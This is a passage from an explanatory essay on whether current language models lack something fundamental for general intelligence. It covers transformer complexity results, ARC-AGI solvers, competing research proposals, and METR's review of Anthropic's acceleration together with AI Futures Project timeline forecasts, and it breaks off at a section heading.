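One of the failures involved three operations. "Surround" puts one colour on both sides of another, "thrice" repeats a colour three times, and "after" swaps the order of the phrases on either side of it. With colour names in place of the made-up words, "red surround blue after blue thrice" should give blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network got this right in only 46% of its attempts. Accuracy also depended on which colour had appeared only on its own in the examples. It was 62% when that colour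 was green and 16% when it was yellow, though the choice should make no difference.

Goodale and Mascarenhas compare this with "blue surround blue after blue thrice", a phrase the network had handled well. The comparison is weaker evidence than they suggest, because every disc in that answer is blue and a mistake about order would not show. The network may not have interpreted the easier phrase correctly either.

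They also didn't test people on their new phrases. They suspect people would do much better, which seems likely for the simplest ones, but people missed about a fifth of Lake and Baroni's original phrases. All of this concerns a small network with a tiny vocabulary, so it is weak evidence about the language models of 2026.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Experiments can show only what particular networks do. Mathematicians have also asked what a transformer could compute if its weights were perfect.

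A transformer processes text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, all positions in the text gather information from other positions at the same time. A longer text adds positions but not layers, so the network has no more steps in which to use one result to find the next.

Two classes of problem describe the consequences.

- *TC⁰* contains the problems that very shallow circuits can solve. The circuits consist of simple gates, including majority gates, which output "yes" if more than half of their inputs are "yes". As the input gets longer, the number of gates may grow polynomially, for example with its square or cube, but the number of layers may not grow at all. Multiplying two long numbers is in TC⁰.
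- *P* contains the problems that an ordinary computer program can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the length of the input. Finding the shortest route through a road network is in P.

Everything in TC⁰ is also in P. Most researchers believe that P contains much more, but nobody has proved it.

A transformer that answers without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, says that essentially all known results support this limit. These results hold when the number of layers is fixed and the numbers inside the network have limited precision. Precision has to be limited because a number with unlimited digits could store any amount of information. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives a version of the result for standard transformers, in which a function in TC⁰ approximates the network's output with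 a tiny error.

### Five cups

Five cups stand in a row in the order A B C D E. The instruction "swap" exchanges the first two cups, and "rotate" moves the last cup to the front. Where is cup A after swap, rotate, swap, rotate, swap?

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap | B A C D E |
| Rotate | E B A C D |
| Swap | B E A C D |
| Rotate | D B E A C |
| Swap | B D E A C |

Cup A is in fourth place. Each new row depends only on the row above and one instruction, so anyone who can write down the rows can follow a list of any length.

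It is much harder to find the answer without writing anything. One shortcut is to combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, since "swap, then rotate" is a single reordering of the five cups. This turns 1,024 instructions into 512, then 256, and after ten rounds only one reordering remains. But a list twice as long needs another round. *NC¹* is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows this slowly and each gate takes only a few inputs. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that if TC⁰ contained this task for five objects, it would contain every problem in NC¹.

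Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes. If so, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the cup problem in one pass for lists of every length. (With four cups this obstacle disappears, because reorderings of four objects have a simpler structure that shallow circuits can exploit.)

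Li and colleagues trained transformers on reorderings of five objects in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. The chain of thought they used was the running results, like the rows in the table.

### What written steps add

A transformer that may write polynomially many steps before it answers can solve every problem in P and no others. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes the result. The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows logarithmically with the input's length.

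The proof has two parts. The first shows that the transformer can solve every problem in P. It can simulate any program that finishes in polynomially many steps by writing down what changes at each step and using that record to compute the next one. Each step is simple enough for a fixed number of layers. The second part shows that the transformer can't solve any problem outside P, because an ordinary computer can carry out all of the transformer's arithmetic in polynomial time.

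Li and colleagues proved a related result for networks with fixed precision. These networks can imitate any circuit of polynomial size if they write out polynomially many steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* credits Li and colleagues with showing that two layers are enough.

A network can also work through intermediate steps without writing them down. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly before they answer. On tasks with a single definite procedure, they can do at least as much as a chain of thought with the same number of steps as they have loops. If that number grows only logarithmically with the size of the input, they can do more. For the cup problem, ten loops could in principle carry out the ten rounds of pairing, but ten written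 rows would cover only ten of the 1,024 instructions.

None of this refutes Fodor and Pylyshyn, who knew that a network could implement any computer. They might have welcomed the result about P. In the cup problem, the transformer writes a row of symbols in which each place holds one cup, then repeatedly applies the same rule to it. That is roughly what they meant by a symbol system, except that the symbols are in the text the transformer writes.

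### What training finds, and how far it extends

These theorems establish whether suitable weights exist, but not whether training will find them or whether a model trained on short problems can handle longer ones. They therefore don't show what language models can do in practice, though people often treat them as if they did.

A model can also fail for reasons other than these limits. Suppose each round of pairing takes four layers. A model with 80 layers could then complete 20 rounds, enough for about a million instructions. If such a model fails on a list of thirty instructions, TC⁰ is not the reason. More likely, the model learned a different method, or none. Similarly, we can't tell from the 20% accuracy of Li and colleagues' networks whether the networks had too few layers or hadn't learned to use them.

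The results of the "jump" experiments also depended on training. Nothing in the theory prevents a network from applying "twice" to a new verb, and networks did much better with more examples or a different training regimen. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that networks are unsystematic by default therefore holds much more for some kinds of training than for others.

Neural networks have trouble with longer sequences even when the rule stays the same. In the SCAN experiment, the networks had learned every word they needed, but accuracy on longer action sequences was only 20.8%, partly because they stopped too soon. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, it scored 60.2%.

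The 2023 network was also limited by the lengths it had seen in training, where its rules always produced between two and eight discs. Goodale and Mascarenhas changed "thrice" to other numbers of repetitions and found that the network could not learn to repeat a disc once or nine times. It even failed to copy answers that were already in its input if they came from rules outside the training range. A new version trained without any rules of length four did not reliably learn to repeat four times, although it had practised with three and five. A person who understands "repeat" would have little trouble with four, but the network had apparently learned something closer to a separate skill for each length.

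Theorists have begun to study when models learn to solve problems longer than those they trained on. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* offers a proof that transformers can learn written reasoning that extends to longer problems, which is a stronger result than showing that suitable weights exist. But proofs about training need simplified conditions, so they can't guarantee the same result for a large model trained on ordinary text. GPT-5.4's drop in accuracy on the longest reworded queues suggests that length may still matter for much larger models.

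### Looking for binding inside a network

A network might also get every answer right without using structured representations. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations and notes that Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference with a language of only four sentences: "*a* loves *a*", "*a* loves *b*", "*b* loves *a*" and "*b* loves *b*". A list of all four would give perfect results without representing *a*, *b* or love as separate parts.

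No list could contain every English sentence, so a model that handles millions of new ones must reuse something it has learned. The question is whether it reuses names and roles, or a collection of separate habits that work for most sentences but fail on others.

In 2017, Lake and Baroni compared the lists of numbers that their failing network produced for different commands. On their measure, 1 means that two lists point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. "Run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the nearest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other actions, which helps explain why it couldn't apply "twice" to "jump".

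Similarity of this kind is only indirect evidence, because a network may represent a fact and never use it. A stronger test is to change the representation and see whether the model's answers change to match. Suppose a model is given the sentence "Ann loves Bill", and researchers find the part of its internal state that seems to bind Ann to the role of lover. They could replace it with the matching part for Carol and ask who loves Bill, whom Carol loves and whether Ann loves anyone. If all the answers change as they should, and the same replacement works for other names and verbs, the model has something much like a variable. If only the first answer changes, the model has probably stored the sentence in several unconnected ways.

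Written notes such as GPT-6 Astra's shorthand can't replace this test, because they show the binding on the page and not inside the network.

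## Proposals for what current systems lack

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks lacked symbols. Researchers who doubt that current systems will lead to AGI now disagree about what those systems are missing. François Chollet wants networks to guide a search for programs, and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, wants to combine them with explicit symbols. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks machines must learn how the physical world works from video and other sensory data. Richard Sutton, Andrej Karpathy and Dwarkesh Patel have each complained that a model stops learning once its developer releases it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks nothing fundamental is missing.

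### Letting a network choose where to search

Ordinary program search becomes impractical for long rules because each extra step multiplies the work. *ARC-AGI 2025*, a review of research on the ARC puzzles, calls the resulting returns on computation logarithmic.

Chollet's remedy is to have a neural network suggest where to look, much as a good chess player considers only a few moves. For the puzzle in which the biggest shape turns red, the loop might go like this:

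1. The network looks at the examples and suggests promising operations. Since one shape changes colour and nothing moves, it suggests recolouring and leaves out rotation.
2. The computer combines the suggestions into candidate programs. With five suggestions per step, there are 625 four-step programs, instead of the 100 million that a library of 100 operations allows.
3. It runs each candidate on the examples and counts the wrong cells.
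4. If a candidate gets every example right, the computer runs it on the test grid. If none does, the network sees the best candidates with their mistakes and suggests changes.
5. The loop continues until a program fits or time runs out.

The network can also leave out an operation that the solution needs. If the right operation is among its five suggestions 90% of the time at each step, the correct four-step program is among the 625 only 66% of the time. The revisions in step 4 give the search another chance to find it.

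Berman, in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, describes a version in which the candidates are instructions in English. The language model Grok 4 writes 30 of them. If none works perfectly, it revises each of the best five. If that fails too, it is given the five highest-scoring instructions together and writes five new ones, for a maximum of 40 candidates per puzzle. English can express rules that are awkward to program, such as "continue the pattern behind the wall", but a model may make mistakes in following them, whereas a computer runs code exactly.

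In 2024, Chollet made his best-known remark on the subject, that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing so much attention and money to language models. He said this before o1 and o3, the models that he and his colleagues now credit with the first signs of fluid intelligence. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet nevertheless presents the remark as a steadfast belief.

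### AlexNot and the very small networks

Case and Danger built a solver called AlexNot to find out how far program search can get without a neural network. It uses hand-written pattern-matchers, based on the core knowledge that the puzzles assume, where Chollet would use a network. The search is evolutionary, so the computer repeatedly varies its better programs and keeps the best of the results.

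AlexNot scores programs by how well they compress the examples, penalizing both errors and complexity. Suppose each operation in a program adds 10 penalty points and each wrong cell adds 3. In the first two examples of the puzzle, "find the biggest shape, turn it red" has a penalty of 20. "Find the leftmost shape, turn it red" is the same length but gets eight cells wrong in the second example, so its penalty is 44. A program that listed the eleven cells to recolour, at 10 points each, would make no errors but have a penalty of 110. The penalty for length steers the search away from programs that memorize the examples.

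AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and cost $0.000035 per puzzle to run. Case and Danger point out that this score is about as good as third place in the 2025 competition. But the competition used hidden puzzles, whereas anyone who designs a solver can study the public ones.

Together with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025 with 24%, AlexNot scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. If AlexNot alone also solves 13% of those puzzles, then NVARC must have missed a little over half of the ones AlexNot solved. This is a rough estimate, because the scores may come from different sets of puzzles, and NVARC might do better on this year's hardware. Other researchers have also found that networks that write programs and networks that draw the answer directly tend to solve different puzzles, even with the same design and training data. Case and Danger see their result as a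 reason to combine neural networks with AI that doesn't use them, not to abandon networks.

Some very small neural networks have also done surprisingly well. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, stores a draft answer and a set of working notes as numbers. The same small network updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and then repeats the process from the new draft. CompressARC trains only on the puzzle it is solving and, like AlexNot, looks for a compact description. The table combines figures from Vahdati and colleagues, Vakde and Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026).

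| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20–34% | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | – |
| Vakde's network | – | 44% | 7% |
| Cognizant's network | 75 million | about 76% | about 17% |
| Eight of Cognizant's networks together | 600 million | about 80% | about 22% |

These results show that a system can learn many ARC rules without training on internet text, but that the skill can be narrow. Cognizant's single network scored less than a quarter as high on ARC-AGI-2 as on the first version, and Vakde's less than a sixth as high. Vahdati and colleagues found that scores generally fell only two- to threefold. The designers also tailored the networks to the task. Cognizant's represents the grid's two dimensions explicitly, and neither network can do anything except ARC puzzles.

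Cognizant's researchers originally planned to train a network to judge candidate answers and so guide an evolutionary search, which is close to what Chollet recommends. That worked less well than they had hoped, and the 76% came from a network they had built only to supply candidates. This is only mild evidence against Chollet, because they were searching for answer grids rather than programs.

The large models are a bigger problem for Chollet, since they score far higher than any of these systems and, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, have no separate program search. He can reply that a long chain of thought is itself a search, in which the model proposes a rule, checks it against the examples and tries another. Evidence against that reply would be a model that learns unfamiliar rules as readily as people do without any chance to try ideas and reject them. Astra's 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3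 with reasoning set to "none" comes fairly close to such evidence, but the model can still test its ideas by making moves in the games.

### Does a code interpreter count as symbols?

Marcus has argued for more than twenty years for *neurosymbolic* systems, in which neural networks recognise patterns and rule-based programs handle reasoning and planning. In an interview published on 7 November, he said that companies had been adding conventional code around their models since late 2023 while telling the public that bigger models explained the progress. He blamed pride and money, saying that a simple story attracts investors more easily, according to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026).

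Marcus's favourite example of a neurosymbolic system is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic accidentally published its source code on 31 March. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus describes a central file of 3,167 lines, full of if-then rules that the founders of AI would have recognised. He says Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. He thinks that even a language model that can run code counts as neurosymbolic, because the code does an important part of the work.

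Given the question "What is 48,271 × 90,533?", a language model that can run code identifies it as multiplication and writes one line of code. An ordinary program then computes the right answer every time. If this is what Marcus means by neurosymbolic, he was right that it would be useful, but current systems no longer lack it.

Claude Code is weaker evidence for a more ambitious claim, that symbols should do much of the reasoning. An Infobae column cites an estimate that 98.4% of Claude Code's more than 500,000 lines are infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. But the number of lines doesn't show which part does the reasoning. The rules in the expert systems of the 1980s contained a specialist's knowledge, but in Claude Code, as the column points out, the knowledge comes from the model, and the surrounding program manages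 permissions, tools and memory.

The ARC-AGI-3 results show that both the model and the harness matter. The Duke harness greatly raised Opus 4.6's score on one game with no change to the model. Scores also rose steeply in the Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal support, so this improvement must come from better models.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites a Tufts University study that compared robot systems on the Tower of Hanoi. With three blocks, a hybrid of neural networks and a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, while the best purely neural system, a language model extended to see and move, managed 34%. With four blocks, which neither kind of system had practised, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural systems never did. The hybrid also used nearly 100 times less energy.

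The result with three blocks is impressive, but the four-block result is weaker evidence about generalization than Marcus suggests. The Tower of Hanoi takes 7 moves with three blocks and 15 with four. If the neural system's mistakes were equally likely at every move, a 34% success rate over 7 moves would fall to about 10% over 15, so a few failed trials in a row would not be surprising. By the same calculation, the hybrid should have succeeded 90% of the time with four blocks, and it did somewhat worse. The puzzle also suits a symbolic planner about as well as any task could, because its rules are exact and complete, so clearing a table after dinner would be a fairer test.

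A model that reasons just as well without symbolic tools would be evidence against the ambitious claim. OpenAI's experimental 2025 olympiad model may be one. It worked in ordinary language and solved one more problem than AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which Marcus counts as neurosymbolic, had together solved the year before. The comparison is rough because the problems were different each year.

Marcus could answer that a written chain of thought is also made of symbols, and his reaction to Astra suggests he would. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) calls it extraordinarily vindicating that the model builds symbolic world models as it plays. But Marcus had wanted researchers to add symbolic machinery to networks. If Astra learned to write its shorthand through ordinary training, they didn't need to, and Amodei could claim the result too. Marcus considers the key question to be how robust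 the ability is, which he says we don't know. He also says neurosymbolic AI is only a starting point, and trustworthy systems still need better knowledge, reasoning and world models.

### Predicting a video without predicting every leaf

LeCun thinks that text contains too little of what people and animals know about the world. A child learns that unsupported cups fall long before reading about it. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed training networks on sensory data with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company based on such ideas.

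A language model can give a probability to every fragment of text that might come next. That doesn't work for video, because there are too many possible next frames to list. A network that has to predict one exact frame will use much of its capacity on details that don't matter. If a cup falls off a table in front of a window, for example, the network has to predict the position of every leaf on the tree outside.

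JEPA makes the prediction in a more abstract form. Call the part of the video that the network sees *x* and the hidden part *y*. One network, *f*, turns *x* into a list of numbers. A second, *f′*, does the same for *y*, and a third, *g*, tries to predict the second list from the first. Training reduces

error = distance between *g*(*f*(*x*)) and *f′*(*y*)

Suppose the lists contain only the cup's height in centimetres and its downward speed in centimetres per second. *g* might take (80, 100) and predict (65, 200) for a tenth of a second later. If the list for the hidden part is actually (65, 198), the error is small, even though every leaf has moved. In a real system the lists are much longer and the numbers have no labels, because the networks learn what to record.

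With this method, the networks could make perfect predictions without learning anything if *f* and *f′* turned every video into (0, 0). Researchers can prevent this by making *f′* a slowly updated copy of *f* that training doesn't adjust directly, or by adding a penalty when the numbers hardly vary from one video to another.

The best evidence for the approach probably comes from robots. In 2025 Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms so that it could predict the effects of movements. Given a picture of the goal, the system compares many possible movements and picks the one whose predicted result has an abstract representation closest to that of the picture. Meta reported that it moved unfamiliar objects to the right place 65% to 80% of the time, in laboratories that were not in its training data. That is a high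 success rate for so little robot data, though moving objects is still far from general intelligence.

One objection is that a detail may be hard to predict and still matter. Training that favours predictable features might discard a thin crack in the cup along with the leaves. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, raises another objection in the chapter on robots and other AI systems with bodies in its report on the future of AI research. AAAI (2025) argues that a system can't learn how to act just by watching video, because it has to test what its own actions cause. V-JEPA 2's second round of training partly addresses this, though the model did not control the robots in the recordings.

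Language models may also be learning world models. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize studied 160 ARC-AGI-3 games played by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that in one game, Opus had discovered by its sixth step that one action turned a container and another poured paint. It never worked out that it should aim the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout. Both models noticed the effects of their actions but failed to combine them into an account of how the game worked. A few months later, Astra was writing down compact and accurate rules for such games.

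We don't know what OpenAI changed, so we can't say that more of the same training was enough. The games also consist of exact coloured cells, without the visual clutter that LeCun's method is meant to ignore. His view would look much weaker if a model trained mainly on text learned to control an unfamiliar robot arm from as little robot data as V-JEPA 2 needed.

### Learning on the job

Patel, who interviews many AI researchers on his podcast, thinks the main obstacle is the lack of *continual learning*, meaning learning that continues during use. In a June 2025 essay, he imagined teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student plays badly, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next one. No student will ever play well, however good the instructions become. He thinks using a language model is much like this, because the model starts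 each job with the same weights.

Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI, made a similar complaint on Patel's podcast that October. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had gone further on the same podcast a month earlier. He argued that language models learn what people would say, not what happens when the models act, so they cannot discover their mistakes during use. He wants systems that learn continually from the results of their own actions. His criticism is awkward for people who believe in scaling, since they often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods with more computation beat human ingenuity.

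Developers can't simply leave a network training continuously, partly because learning something new tends to damage what it learned before. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Take a tiny network that multiplies its first input by *a* and its second by *b*, then adds the results. With *a* = 5 and *b* = 5, it correctly gives 10 for the inputs (1, 1). Suppose it is then trained to give 8 for (1, 0). Only *a* affects that answer, so training raises *a* to 8, and (1, 1) now gives 13. Training on both cases together would have produced *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, which give both correct answers. Mixing old examples into the new training reduces forgetting but requires more computation.

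There are also practical difficulties. A company that serves millions of customers would have to keep separate weights for each of them or risk revealing one customer's secrets to another. Its safety tests would apply only to the model as it was when tested.

The time-horizon studies give some idea of how much continual learning would help. Researchers who know a project may work up to ten times as fast as skilled newcomers, and a model with fixed weights can gain only part of that familiarity. Like continual learning, test-time training changes the weights during use. It brought the big jump in ARC-AGI-1 scores in 2024, but it restores the old weights after every puzzle, so the model doesn't carry what it learned over to the next one.

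The strongest reply is that a system can learn a great deal without changing its weights. Lake and Baroni's network worked out each new language from the examples in its input, and Astra learns the rules of a game while it plays. If a harness saves good notes and shows them to the model at the right time, the model might behave as though it had learned permanently. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists continuous learning and structured memory of past events among the gaps that AAAI's panel identified in spring 2025. Better notes may at least fill part of the memory gap.

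Notes work well for facts, such as which customer wants invoices in euros. Whether they work for skills is less clear, which is why Patel chose the saxophone as his example. Researchers could settle much of this by having an agent do the same unfamiliar office job for six months with fixed weights and its own notes. Patel would have a strong case if the agent stopped improving after a week, but his obstacle would be smaller than he thinks if it improved about as much as a new employee.

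### More of the same

Amodei's view goes back to a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017. As he put it on Patel's podcast in February 2026, clever new methods don't matter very much, and computing power, data and the amount of training matter more. People who share this view expect present methods to gradually fill the gaps above. Pretraining on text and video would supply knowledge of the world, and reinforcement learning would teach models how to use it. Test-time compute would let them search for solutions, and agents would use tools for calculation and files for memory.

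Developers can measure whether pretraining is still improving. In early December, thezvi reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI had published the *perplexity* of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to follow progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of text. If a model gives the correct fragment a probability of 1/4 in one place and 1/16 in another, the geometric mean is 1/8, so its perplexity is 8, and it is as uncertain as someone choosing between eight equally likely options. A steady fall would show that larger models still learn more from text, but not how much of that learning helps with unfamiliar work.

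The record since 2024 is the best argument for Amodei's side. Each time critics said that language models could not do something, such as learn a new game or solve an open problem in mathematics, later models of broadly the same kind did it, often within a year or two. But rewarding models for long chains of thought was a new method, and many of those results would probably not have happened without it.

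The best argument that current systems lack something fundamental is that progress has been fastest where a program can check the answer. In METR's November tests, models that did well on long software jobs designed evaluations that none of METR's researchers considered useful. A newer model isn't always better for ordinary work either. thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest leading model, more intelligent than the one before but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. If several more generations brought large gains in mathematics and programming but almost none in work that needs judgement, it would be hard to maintain that nothing fundamental is missing.

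### The survey behind the 76%

Sceptics often cite a survey that AAAI ran for its report. According to the report, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. That wording covers every current approach and doesn't define scaling up, so someone who expected AGI to come from language models plus one more good idea could have answered "unlikely". The result therefore doesn't show that three-quarters of AI researchers reject language models as a path to AGI, though people often read it that way.

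The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other systems with bodies, so the 76% is probably a share of those who chose the AGI topic, who may have held stronger opinions about AGI than the other respondents.

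Another question was how much of a system would have to consist of symbolic techniques for it to reason at a human level. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half. This is weaker support for Marcus than it sounds, because nobody knows how to measure such a share. Claude Code has long been more than half symbolic if measured by lines of code, though almost all of its computation happens in the neural network.

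AAAI published the report in March 2025, before ARC-AGI-3 existed and before AI systems began to solve well-known open problems in mathematics. What has happened since should make a forecaster less confident in the respondents' pessimism, although it doesn't prove them wrong. Most of them predicted that scaling would not lead to AGI, and few people claim that AGI has arrived. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof truly amazing but cites it as a reason to think AGI hasn't arrived, because AGI wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide the work. He is right that Alpöge's part was large, but proving the Riemann hypothesis alone is too strict a test of AGI, since most mathematicians couldn't have done it either.

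### Systems that already contain parts of each proposal

Several of these proposals are now used in ordinary products. A programming agent that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again follows much the same loop as Chollet's guided search. It runs its code on a conventional interpreter, which satisfies at least Marcus's modest claim. Agents also keep notes between sessions, a limited form of learning during use. Permanently changing a model's weights while customers use it is much rarer, and no leading language model is known to rely on LeCun's training objective.

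This makes success hard to interpret. The Riemann proof came from a language model trained at enormous expense, a symbolic proof checker and a human expert. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the model and the checker as fundamentally different, one fuzzy and statistical, the other formal and literal. The result alone can't show how much each contributed, so Amodei can credit the scale of the model, and Marcus can credit the checker or the mathematician.

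The same system can also fit more than one proposal. A company might train a network on millions of step-by-step records of running programs, until the network can execute a program in its chain of thought without an interpreter. Marcus could say that the network has learned to process symbols, and Amodei could say that it needed only more data, even if they agreed about everything the system does.

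Researchers could measure how much each part of a system contributes by removing one part at a time and seeing what the system can no longer do. They could give the same model the same problems and the same budget, with and without a code interpreter, or let one copy keep its notes while another starts each day without them. Outsiders can run some of these tests on public models. But only the companies that build the leading models can retrain one without a particular ingredient, such as reinforcement learning, and they have little reason to pay for a second model that they expect to be worse.

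## Forecasts from trends: the AI Futures Project and its critics

Outsiders rarely see how the leading companies build their models, but in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR study its internal records. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and this persuaded a well-known group of forecasters that AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027. They derived that date from test scores in several steps, some much better supported than others.

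### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, quotes METR's description of what it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, counts of code and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews. It then wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its conclusions and to say which relied on missing evidence.

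ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold the explanation, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

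The main public estimate of the speedup comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the figure at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. These models matter because one big jump can tilt a line fitted to a single year. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview alone brought more than eight months of progress in two months. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there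 was one such jump and no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

METR's overall judgement also draws on the evidence that Anthropic removed. METR thinks the pace is roughly double that of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. People still run the research, mostly using AI as an assistant.

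### From 1.9 to a date

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass people. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but thought AGI would more likely than not come later.

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Simple arithmetic gives about the same figure. The pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and the 80% of that increase attributed to AI is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72. With the same 80% share, the result is 1.24 if the true acceleration was 1.3, and 2.6 if it was 3. If AI caused only half of the 1.9-fold acceleration, the result is 1.45.

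The group then used several methods to forecast the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone for its research than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Method | What it assumes or extends | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reports of how much AI speeds up work | Mid-2028 |
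| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing speed-up that comes with each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A runaway improvement in software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |

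Several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so the agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems. If Anthropic's index or staff overstate the recent gains, several of the dates are too early.

**Research taste** is the ability to tell which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Forecasting when AI will have enough of it requires knowing how much it has now, how much a SAR needs and how fast it is improving. If a median researcher scores 0 on some scale of taste and a SAR needs 3, an AI that scored 0 in September 2026 and gained 1.5 points a year would reach 3 in September 2028. At twice that pace, it would get there in September 2027 without any further acceleration. Starting from −1 at the faster pace would add four months.

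These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to find because research taste has no accepted scale. The group's forecast therefore has to assume that taste improves along with the abilities that benchmarks measure.

**Labour uplift** is how many times faster AI makes people work. An uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help, so the group subtracts 1 and looks at how long the remainder takes to double. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had already used this method in August to forecast the automation of coding.

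A survey by METR (2026) illustrates this kind of extrapolation, though it concerns the value of people's work instead of its speed. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The excess over 1 therefore rose from 0.3 to 1.0, doubling about every seven months. Another year at this rate would bring the multiplier to about 4.3 in March 2027, but respondents expected only 2.5.

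The method doesn't depend much on exactly how much uplift a SAR would provide, because doubling the requirement delays the date by only one doubling time. For the same reason, it doesn't matter much if people always report twice the true gain. But if they exaggerate more as they get more excited about AI, their reports will show growth that isn't real.

This is a worry at Anthropic. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

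### The forecast that gave it under 4%

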